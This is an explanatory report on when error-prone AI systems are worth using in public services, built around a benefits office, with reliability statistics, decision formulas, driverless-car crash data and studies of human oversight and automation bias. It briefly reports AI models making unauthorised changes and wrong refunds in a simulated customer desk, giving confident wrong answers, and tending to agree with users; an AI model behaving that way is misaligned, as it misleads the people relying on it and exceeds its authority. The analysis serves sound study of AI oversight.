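These scores are not error rates. A true claim lowers the score if the reference omits it, while one false claim among twenty barely changes the score, even if that claim is the deadline for an appeal. $R$ also counts supported claims, not the facts covered, so an answer could leave out the deadline and still get full marks. The judge was a small Llama model, one of the 11 under test, although its verdicts agreed well with human checkers' verdicts on a sample. The results also don't cover GOV.UK Chat, the government's own assistant. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) discusses that assistant's two public pilots.

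The second International AI Safety Report, a scientific review published in February 2026, supports the finding about overconfidence. It concluded that even leading models still give "confident but incorrect answers at significant rates", as quoted by Computer Weekly.

### Getting the same result twice

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether models had become more dependable as they became more capable. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates a customer service desk that changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. Because tests can contain such errors, an office that buys a system based on a published score is also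 relying on the people who wrote the test.

Each task was run five times, and consistency was scored as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. A model scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. Even the newest models were only modestly consistent, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The combined reliability score, which also covers robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench over the two years and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more.

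The models performed well when the researchers made the surrounding software fail, but many did worse when the same instruction was worded differently. This is a problem for a benefits office, because claimants will describe the same missing payslip in many different ways.

In recent models, stated confidence is closer to the actual success rate. But on GAIA the models got no better at giving their right answers more confidence than their wrong ones, and some of the newest got worse. If a model reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, its confidence matches its success rate exactly, but a call screener could not use it to decide which scores to doubt. Dorsch and Deroy propose showing screeners a confidence level beside each score, which requires models that give right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

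The researchers also used τ-bench to check whether the models stayed within their authority. The models had to make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, verify the customer's identity, and resist attempts to get round company policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than the older ones, and most breaches were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach. This is encouraging, but four written rules in a simulation cover few of the ways a system can exceed its authority, and a real office has many unwritten rules.

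Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also tested each set with only one arrangement of supporting software, and another might give different results. An office that wants to know how reliably an agent handles its letters will have to test the agent on them.

### How many clean trials does it take?

Suppose the office tests a system on $n$ cases and finds no errors. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

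$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean letters, the office can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 letter in 100 is faulty. A clean sample of 2,000 files lowers the bound to 0.15%, which still allows up to 75 wrong decisions in a year of 50,000 claims. To show that the system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, the office needs about 30,000 clean trials.

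Someone also has to know the right answer in every trial. At ten minutes a file, checking 30,000 files takes 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of one officer's time. Even then, 30,000 trials are enough only if the system makes no errors. A single error raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the office would need some 47,000 trials to support the same claim.

Extensive testing may be worth it for software that will decide claims for a decade, but testing alone cannot supply the evidence needed for more dangerous systems. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from the aviation standard of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. It uses a rule of thumb, more generous than the rule of three, that a system that has run for $n$ hours without a failure has about a 50% chance of running for another $n$ hours without one.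 Even under this rule, testing to the aviation standard would take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and a thousand copies running in parallel would still need more than a century.

Aircraft makers don't rely on testing alone to show that an aircraft is reliable. Engineers also examine its design and construction until they have good reason to think it has few or no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if the engineers are 95% confident of this before testing starts, $n$ hours without failure can support a prediction of about $10n$ more. The makers also need only enough evidence to cover the first year, when few of the aircraft are flying. That year's record then supports the prediction for the next.

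Nobody can yet examine a neural network in this way, so an office testing one starts without the prior confidence and does not get the tenfold gain. The lack of separately testable parts, which Boiten complains about, is therefore a measurable disadvantage, and it matters most for failures that must be extremely rare.

### When the tests no longer fit

The rule of three holds only if the test cases are drawn at random from those the system will handle and the future resembles the past. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these conditions demanding even for a modest target such as one failure in a thousand. A change in the benefit rules is enough to violate them. Majithia and colleagues expect their benchmark to go out of date almost as soon as they release it, because gov.uk changes constantly.

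The cases also have to be independent. Thirty thousand renewals from pensioners whose circumstances haven't changed may amount to little more than one easy case repeated many times. A low overall failure rate can also hide a high failure rate in a small group. If only 4 claimants in 50,000 are guardians of orphaned children, the software could get all 4 wrong and still fail less than once in 10,000 cases.

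Updating the model weakens the evidence even if nothing changes at the office, because the 30,000 clean trials tested the old version and, as Boiten warns, retraining can introduce new faults. The trials are still some evidence, since the new version is probably similar to the old one, but nobody can say how similar without testing it.

Rerunning the old files takes little work, because the office already knows the right answers, and it will catch many new faults. But if the supplier keeps adjusting the model until it gets those files right, they are no longer a random sample, and a run with no errors no longer supports the 3/n bound. The office needs a supply of fresh files that the supplier has never seen. It also needs a contract that requires the supplier to report any change to the model, so that it knows when to use them.

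### Putting guards around the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby propose designing the whole system so that its safety depends as little as possible on the AI. They contrast this "dependability" approach with a "trustworthiness" approach, which relies on training, internal restrictions and testing to make the AI itself safe enough. They accept that real systems will usually need some of both.

The dependability approach surrounds the AI with simpler parts, called guards, that check its behaviour while it runs. When a guard finds a problem, it blocks the action or switches to a safe alternative. A guard may use some AI as long as another guard checks it, but the outermost guards should be conventional software that engineers can examine line by line. Engineers can then make strong claims about the whole system while assuming very little about the AI.

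In the benefits office, an AI model might draft a letter and pass it to a short conventional program. The program looks up the weekly rate in the official table, recalculates the appeal deadline, and stops the letter if either is wrong or missing. Stopped letters go to an officer. Neither the model nor the program can suspend a payment.

Suppose the model makes such a mistake in 1 letter out of 100 and the guard misses 1 in 100 of those mistakes. Then only 1 letter in 10,000 goes out with a wrong rate or deadline. To show by testing that the guard misses fewer than 1 real mistake in 100, the guard would have to catch about 300 real mistakes without missing any, and the model would have to write about 30,000 letters to produce that many. But the guard is simple enough to understand, so engineers can check its date calculation directly, as they do with other critical software, and need far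 fewer trials.

The approach works best where people can define failure exactly, which Bloomfield and Rushby admit is often difficult. A guard for a self-driving car needs the positions of other vehicles, which only AI can provide, so the guard has some of the unreliability it was meant to contain. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several kinds of sensor and model, in the hope that these will not all fail together, but they list the assurance of AI-based perception among the problems that still need research.

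They also warn that many disasters happen when every part works as its designers intended but the parts interact badly. For instance, the guard in the benefits office might correctly stop 400 letters on the day the rates change, and leave them in a queue that one officer cannot clear before the appeal deadlines pass. Engineers who treated the software as the whole system would miss this problem, because the failure lies in the staffing.

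A simple program can confirm that a letter gives the right deadline, but it cannot determine whether the letter describes the claimant's medical evidence fairly or gives the real reason for a refusal. To catch these mistakes before the letter goes out, an officer would have to read it against the file.

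## When is an error-prone system still worth using?

Reading every letter against the file takes up officers' time. The benefits office could spend that time, let the letters go out unread, or keep the software out of the work altogether. The best choice depends on six quantities, which the office can estimate at least roughly:

- $r$, the chance that the system's output is correct
- $B$, the benefit of a correct output
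- $H$, the harm of an error that takes effect
- $V$, the average value of a case that staff handle alone, allowing for their mistakes, delays and wages
- $d$, the detection rate, or the share of the system's errors that human checkers catch
- $c$, the cost of checking one case

### The decision rule

If nobody checks the output, each case brings the benefit $B$ with probability $r$ and the harm $H$ otherwise. Unchecked use is worthwhile when this is better on average than leaving the case to staff:

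$$rB - (1-r)H > V \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r > \frac{V+H}{B+H}$$

With checking, some errors never take effect. Suppose that staff redo every case in which they catch an error, which gives it the value $V$, and that they never reject a correct output by mistake. Checked use is then worthwhile when:

$$rB + (1-r)\,[dV - (1-d)H] - c > V$$

Suppose the software decides claims and gets 95% of them right. A correct decision earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 200, a claim handled by staff alone earns 6, and checking subtracts 1. Without checking, the software averages 9.5 − 10 = −0.5 points per claim, well below the staff's 6. It would have to be right more than 98.1% of the time to beat them.

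If checkers catch 80% of the errors, the yield rises to 6.74 and the software is worth using. If they catch only half, the yield is 3.65 and the office should leave the claims to staff. The break-even detection rate is about 73%. To justify using the software, an office therefore has to know what share of the errors its checkers catch, not just that someone checks the decisions.

Checking adds $(1-r)d(V+H)$ to the value of each case, minus whatever the checking itself uses up. In the example with $d = 0.8$, it adds 8.24 points and uses up 1 point. If the software were right 99% of the time and the checkers caught half its errors, checking would add only 1.03 points, so the office would lose almost nothing by dropping it.

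Real checkers sometimes reject correct outputs. Each false alarm replaces a decision worth 10 points with one worth 6, so if checkers reject a share $f$ of the correct decisions, the office loses $0.95 \times 4 \times f$, or $3.8f$, points per claim. At $d = 0.8$, checked use still scores higher than staff as long as $f$ is below about 19%.

The result also depends on how bad the office thinks an error is. At $H = 200$, one wrong decision cancels out 20 correct ones. If $H$ were below 70, the same software would be worth using without checks. An office that wants to automate could justify it by underestimating the harm, so it should publish its estimate and explain how it was reached.

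$V$ matters as much. Suppose officers decide 6 claims in 100 wrongly, and their decisions otherwise have the same benefits and costs as the software's. Then $V$ is 9.4 − 12 = −2.6, and even the unchecked software does better than they do. If a backlog causes long waits that reduce $V$ from 6 to 2, checked use at $d = 0.5$, which yields 3.55, becomes worthwhile. An office that lets its service decline will therefore find it easier to justify poor software. The office should also compare the software with spending the same money on more officers.

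### Passing doubtful cases to a person

The office doesn't have to treat all claims alike. C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, found the best rule for deciding when such a machine should decline to answer. In Chow's rule, the machine answers only if its chance of being right about the case in front of it is above a threshold, which depends on the costs of an error and of declining. With the office's figures, the threshold is the same 98.1% as before, but it now applies to each claim separately:

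$$q \geq \frac{V+H}{B+H}$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the system is right about this particular claim.

Suppose the software is right 99.5% of the time on 80% of claims and 77% of the time on the other 20%, which still averages 95%. If the office lets the software decide the first group unchecked and gives the second to staff, the yield is $0.8 \times 8.95 + 0.2 \times 6 = 8.36$ points per claim. That is a higher yield than having officers check every decision and catch 80% of the errors.

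This works only if the system can identify which claims are doubtful. If it passed on a random fifth of the claims, the yield would be 0.8. If its accuracy on the supposedly easy claims were 97% instead of 99.5%, the yield would be about 4.2, which is worse than using staff alone. Current models do this poorly. The chatbots that Majithia and colleagues tested almost never declined to answer a question, and Rabanser and colleagues found that models have improved little at assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A simple rule written by the office, such as sending every self-employed claimant's file to an officer, may separate doubtful claims from easy ones better than the model's confidence does.

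The calculation also assumes that staff do as well on the doubtful cases as on the others, but the doubtful cases are probably harder. Staff may also see less of the case than the machine does. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes how a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car's software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus. According to the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody was hurt. Chow's rule would have favoured asking for help if the software was unsure, but the worker gave the wrong answer.

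### Correlated errors

When one system decides every case, it can make the same mistake in many of them. This doesn't change the average number of errors. With 50,000 claims a year and 95% accuracy, the office should expect 2,500 wrong decisions whether or not the errors are related. Correlation changes how far the total can stray from that average. If $N$ is the number of claims and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on any two of them, the standard deviation of the total is:

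$$\sqrt{N\,r(1-r)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]}$$

Suppose a system makes 50,000 decisions a year and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, for an average of 2,500 wrong decisions a year. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the yearly total is about 49, so nearly every year would bring between 2,400 and 2,600 wrong decisions. A correlation of just 0.01 between errors raises the standard deviation to about 1,090, and the total might then be a few hundred in one year and nearly 5,000 in another.

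Errors that arrive together usually do more harm. An appeals team that can reopen 50 cases a week can deal with 2,500 errors spread over a year. If all 2,500 come in the week after a rule change, the last claimants will wait almost a year, and more people will lose their homes. The office should therefore use a higher $H$ for a system that decides all the claims than for an officer who decides a thousand. Officers can also make the same mistake if their guidance is faulty, but they are less likely to all misread guidance in the same way.

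On the other hand, a shared error is easier to notice, and one correction can remove it everywhere. Waymo's experience with school buses makes this advantage look less certain. In December 2025 the company announced a software recall of more than 3,000 vehicles, because they could slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it while its lights were still flashing. Waymo said it had updated all of them by mid-November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after that date. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate. Austin's school district alone had documented 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing the street.

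The regulator has not yet established the cause, and the Austin incident shows that a remote worker's mistake can produce the same violation. But an office should not count on a quick repair when it estimates the harm of a shared error. It should confirm that the correction works on new cases before returning the system to full use.

### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

The decision rule uses a single value for $r$, but the office may be unsure what $r$ is. Suppose the office is considering new software that it would use unchecked. It is 95% confident that the software gets 99 claims in 100 right, but thinks there is a 5% chance that it gets only 90 right. The average is 98.55%, just above the threshold, and the expected yield is 6.96 points per claim against 6 for staff, so under the rule the office should start using the software at once.

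Now suppose a year of use or testing would show which figure is right, and the office is planning for ten years. The totals below are for each claim the office handles per year.

| Plan | Total value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Start now, and return to staff after a year if the software is bad | 77.2 |
| Test for a year while staff decide, then choose | 76.2 |
| Start now, with no way of returning to staff | 69.6 |
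| Never use the software | 60.0 |

Starting now is best if the office can reverse the decision later. If it can't, perhaps because it will have dismissed its experienced officers, a year of testing is worth much more than a year of slightly better decisions. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value".

Harm to a claimant can also be irreversible. Back pay will not restore a lost flat, so losing one raises $H$ and therefore requires the software to be more accurate, but it doesn't prevent the office from returning to staff next year. The office still has to count the people harmed during the first year even if it has kept its officers. If it has dismissed them, it may go on harming people after it discovers the problem.

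Waiting has option value only if the office learns something in the meantime. In the example, if the office waits a year without testing, it loses about one point per claim and is as uncertain as before.

### The cost of waiting

In road safety, the cost of waiting includes deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), from the American research organisation RAND, gives the best-known argument against holding back an imperfect technology. It compares allowing driverless cars onto the market when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are much safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios for the United States:

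| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | nearly perfect |
| Year in which the cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year in which they cover 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra and Groves ran 500 such scenarios. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes their finding that the 10% policy saved more lives than waiting for cars that were 75% or 90% safer. This held in nearly all the scenarios over the short term and in every one over the long term.

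The results of the two published scenarios depend heavily on their assumptions. The early cars are safer than people from the first day, so every mile they take over from an average driver reduces deaths. They reach 90% five years before the late cars go on sale, and they are also ahead in adoption, so the late cars cannot catch up in any year. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that users supply the rates of adoption and improvement, which the model does not predict. Users also supply other figures, such as the growth in traffic and the improvement in ordinary cars.

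The most important assumption is that the cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. RAND reasons that machine learning depends on experience, which small test fleets gather slowly. If developers could learn as much from simulation or from cars with safety drivers, delaying the launch would do less harm.

Kalra herself does not recommend launching as soon as the cars are slightly better than people. She warns that a crash could cause a backlash that stops the industry and costs the most lives of all, and she thinks the right moment is "probably somewhere in between". Two crashes have since shown that her worry was reasonable. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, say these crashes were enough to shut down both programmes.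 Launching too early can therefore close off later options, just as dismissing the officers would. Kalra had a connection to the industry, since her spouse was then president of the robotics company Nuro. RAND discloses this and says he had no influence on the report.

RAND's argument is strong against anyone who demands near-perfection from a system already known to be better than people, but it offers much less guidance when nobody knows whether the system is better. RAND acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted way to find out. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a study that estimated it would take hundreds of millions of miles of test driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

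### The crash records of driverless cars

Some of that evidence now exists. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. In an earlier update, when its cars drove over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, taking the fleet off the road for three months would have led to about 11 more such crashes.

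These are the company's own figures, although it publishes the data behind them. Teoh and colleagues provide an outside check in a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, when companies had to report even trivial contact. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They considered 78% of the incidents too minor to report.

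On this measure, Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, partly because about half the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo supplied the study's mileage data and lists the IIHS's chief research officer among its research partners.

The size of the benefit depends on the baseline. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure is 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for crashes that drivers never reported and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes across the wider urban area. Waymo's cars have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers in both comparisons, by 90% in Waymo's and about 76%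 in Teoh and colleagues'.

Both baselines include drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues caution that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not make a car "safe". But the right comparison for deciding whether to allow the cars at all is the drivers they would replace, including the drunk ones. A regulator deciding whether Waymo could reasonably do better should instead compare it with a sober, attentive driver.

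There is still too little evidence to judge whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, there would be about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so the absence of any in Waymo's record is very weak evidence that its cars are less deadly. Waymo says it still has not driven far enough to measure its effect on deaths. In Austin, where the study had little data, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers. David Zipper (2026) answers the question in his title, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, with "We Don't Know". That is a fair conclusion about deaths and about driverless cars in general, but it is too sceptical about injuries involving Waymo's cars in the cities where they have driven most.

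Waymo's record is also not evidence that other companies' cars are safe. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, counts nine crashes in roughly 500,000 miles by Tesla's cars in Austin between July and November 2025, even though each car carried a safety monitor. By Teoh and colleagues' figures, human drivers there would have had about two police-reported crashes over that distance. The comparison is rough, because companies must report some crashes that drivers would not take to the police. Tesla's cars may therefore be less dangerous than the raw numbers suggest, but the comparison gives no support for removing the monitors.

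Waymo expanded in stages, an option that RAND's two scenarios leave out. In Phoenix, its cars drove about 74,000 miles without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Limiting the miles at first let the company gather evidence while a fault could affect only a few people. Expanding in stages avoids much of the harm of waiting and is usually better than either a full launch or a ban.

A system with a good overall record can still fail repeatedly at one task, as the cars did with school buses. If the fault persists, keeping the cars away from school bus routes at the start and end of the school day would preserve most of the benefit of using them.

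A benefits office has less reason to hurry than RAND's argument suggests. Crashes are hard to miss, so developers can learn from them, but a wrongly refused claimant may give up, and then nobody learns from the mistake. The office can also test the software alongside its officers and gain most of the experience without the harm. It has more reason to hurry where the backlog is long and claimants are already losing their homes.

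### What the calculation leaves out

The decision rule adds up benefits and harms without regard to who receives them. Suppose that half the claimants have savings and would each lose 20 points from a wrong refusal, while the other half have none and would lose 380. The average loss is still 200. With 95% accuracy and no checks, the software yields 8.5 points per claim for the first group and −9.5 for the second. If staff handling is worth 6 points per claim for both groups, the office could let the software decide claims from people with savings and have staff handle the rest, whereas if it had looked only at the average, it would have rejected unchecked use for everyone.

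Separate calculations also help when accuracy differs between groups, but each group needs enough cases, and even a large dataset may contain too few. Teoh and colleagues found only three Waymo crashes involving cyclists, so their estimate of the cyclist crash rate ranged from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. With data from more miles, Waymo now reports 86% fewer crashes that injure cyclists. Before such figures existed, the lower overall crash rate was weak evidence that cyclists were safer.

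Even a separate calculation for each group lets some people's gains offset another person's loss. At $H = 200$, the office counts 20 correct decisions as balancing one wrong refusal, but the claimant who lost her flat is no better off because 20 other people got their money. Many people accept such trades when everyone faces the same small risk and expects to benefit overall, as with road traffic. The trades are harder to defend when the same people are harmed by the errors every time.

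Some claims cannot be traded off in this way. If Susienka is right that people are owed a human decision on grave matters, they are still owed one when the software has a higher yield. Legal rights work similarly. The office can first rule out any use that would deny claimants reasons for a decision or a fair chance to contest it, then use the calculation to choose among the remaining uses. Rights also limit what the office may do after an error. If correcting one wrong refusal would take 250 points' worth of staff time and prevent 200 points of harm, leaving the mistake alone scores better, but the claimant is still legally entitled to her benefit and the office has to pay it.

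## How much does human oversight make up for an AI system's errors?

A wrongly refused claimant gets her benefit only if someone notices the mistake. In the earlier example, officers had to catch about 73% of the software's errors for the software with their checks to be better than leaving claims to staff. Much of the evidence on whether people catch that many errors in practice comes from medicine, where researchers can often establish the right answer later.

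### Better results with AI than without

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening supported by AI. The AI gave each examination a risk score. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the trial's rule was that one radiologist would read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two would read those scored 10. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

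*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) brings together the trial's three published analyses. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those without it, and the reading workload was 44% lower. Because finding more cancers would be less reassuring if the programme also missed more dangerous ones, the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are detected between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

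*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Using the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, that is roughly 82 women against 93. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher in the AI group. They estimated that the rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support narrowly met that limit. The trial makes it unlikely that AI support is much worse, but it doesn't establish that AI support prevents interval cancers. Screening with AI found a larger share of the cancers present, 80.5% against 73.8%, and cleared the same share of healthy women, 98.5%. None of the three analyses measured deaths, or how many of the extra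 cancers found would never have caused harm.

The MASAI trial is strong evidence for using AI with radiologists in breast screening, but weaker evidence that radiologists catch an AI's mistakes, because no group of women was screened by AI alone. A radiologist still looked at every image, and the work saved came mainly from dropping the second reader. A benefits office could copy this arrangement only if two officers already decided each claim.

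*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI tool that checked clinicians' work at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to review each patient's record as the clinician filled it in. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell signalled advice. A red alert interrupted the clinician, who had to acknowledge it before going on but could leave the decision unchanged.

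Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to receive the tool, AI Consult. The reported total is 39,849 visits, although the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. Their patients were not significantly more likely to report feeling better.

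OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and selected the raters, so a separately funded trial was valuable. The Gates Foundation funded one, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The trial, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinicians at 16 Penda facilities and mainly measured whether treatment failed within 14 days. ReachMD reports that it failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, even though documentation and treatment planning improved. With so few failures in either group, the trial could have missed a modest effect. Patients might also have recovered from many of the errors anyway.

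In the Nairobi clinics, a person made each decision and the AI raised objections. When offices promise human oversight, they usually mean that the AI answers and a person objects if the answer looks wrong. The evidence for the second arrangement is much less encouraging.

### How many errors do checkers catch?

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to checking a benefits office's letters, planting errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians reviewing the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. They did about equally badly whether a draft contained something false or left something out. If officers checked claims no better than this, their detection rate would be less than half what the office needs.

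People also miss errors when no AI is involved. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only 1 of 79 human reviews caught a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper. The physicians may therefore have performed poorly partly because finished work is hard to check, whether or not an AI wrote it.

An office may nevertheless expect two imperfect decision-makers to be much safer than one. Suppose the software is wrong about 5 claims in 100, and an officer working alone is wrong about 6 in 100. The chance that an error survives the check is:

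$$P(\text{error survives}) = P(\text{AI wrong}) \times P(\text{checker misses it} \mid \text{AI wrong})$$

If the software and the officer made mistakes independently, both would be wrong on 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3% of claims, or 150 of the year's 50,000. If the officer misses 70% of the software's errors, roughly the share the physicians missed, both are wrong on 3.5%, or 1,750 claims. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the same point about doctors, that a second reader improves safety only if the two don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Both the software and the officer may misread an illegible payslip. The officer also sees the software's answer before forming her own, so her judgement isn't independent.

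Earlier research had cast doubt on oversight as a general remedy. In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people could not do much of the oversight required. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But a pair can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the person alone, which is an improvement for an office that would never let the software decide by itself.

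A trial that Sánchez reviews used fictional patients and a model that is now old, but it still shows that access to good advice does not ensure that people use it well. Researchers gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and randomly allowed half of them to consult GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, although the trial did not test this explanation.

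An overseer therefore has to avoid both accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones. Telling overseers to be more suspicious reduces the first mistake but increases the second.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The clearest measurement in Sánchez's review comes from an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did best, but their accuracy still fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to 46% when it was wrong.

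That experiment used no real AI. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a clinical system's would be, and no patient could be hurt. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often radiologists would follow one in an ordinary clinic.

People can also be misled by the absence of a warning. In one study, 10 breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, working unaided, found a median of 71% of the cancers that an AI had failed to mark. With the AI's prompts on the screen, they found only 39%. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases. Still, officers whose software highlights the doubtful paragraphs in a file may likewise read the other paragraphs less carefully.

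In another experiment, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert, which suggests that the problem is not specific to machines. People who are unsure tend to follow whoever seems to know. Language models may make this worse. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point to the models' confident tone and tendency to agree with users, which can lead people to assume that a polished answer is accurate.

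Training does not reliably prevent the problem. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Researchers randomly assigned some of them to receive a language model's suggestions, which contained serious errors in three of six cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the rest. The course therefore didn't eliminate the effect, and whether it reduced the effect is unknown because the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

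### Too little time, and too little happening

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation leaves people with work they do badly. Designers give the machine the routine work because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Watching a process that rarely goes wrong is tedious, so the person's attention drifts. Taking over also requires skills that the person no longer practises.

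Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants, but *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same analysis to current systems. It adds that employers often make the problem worse by setting productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly.

An officer who has to approve 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. She can read a letter in that time, but she probably can't open the claimant's file and compare the two. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can do 48 a day, and the office needs more than eight officers to check all 400 properly.

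*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured what hurried checking misses, using an AI, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the checker. The AI reviewed drafts that gave three financial figures for each of three companies, and it could look up lines in the companies' accounts. It caught none of the defective drafts with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The experiment did not test people, but an officer faces the same difficulty, because they can't tell a wrong income figure from a right one without opening the payslip.

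The same experiment put a price on checking. Each look-up cost 3 minutes and each error that escaped cost 10 hours, or 600 minutes. If $q$ is the chance that a draft contains an error, checking all nine lines is worthwhile when:

$$600q > 9 \times 3 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > 4.5\%$$

Suppose better software reduces the error rate from 6% to 2%. A full check now saves 12 minutes on average and takes 27, so it makes sense to check less, and the detection rate falls as a result. Checking less is reasonable if an error does no harm beyond the 10 hours lost. But an officer with a daily target loses the 27 minutes herself, while the claimant bears most of the harm from an error, so she has reason to stop checking well before stopping is in the claimant's interest.

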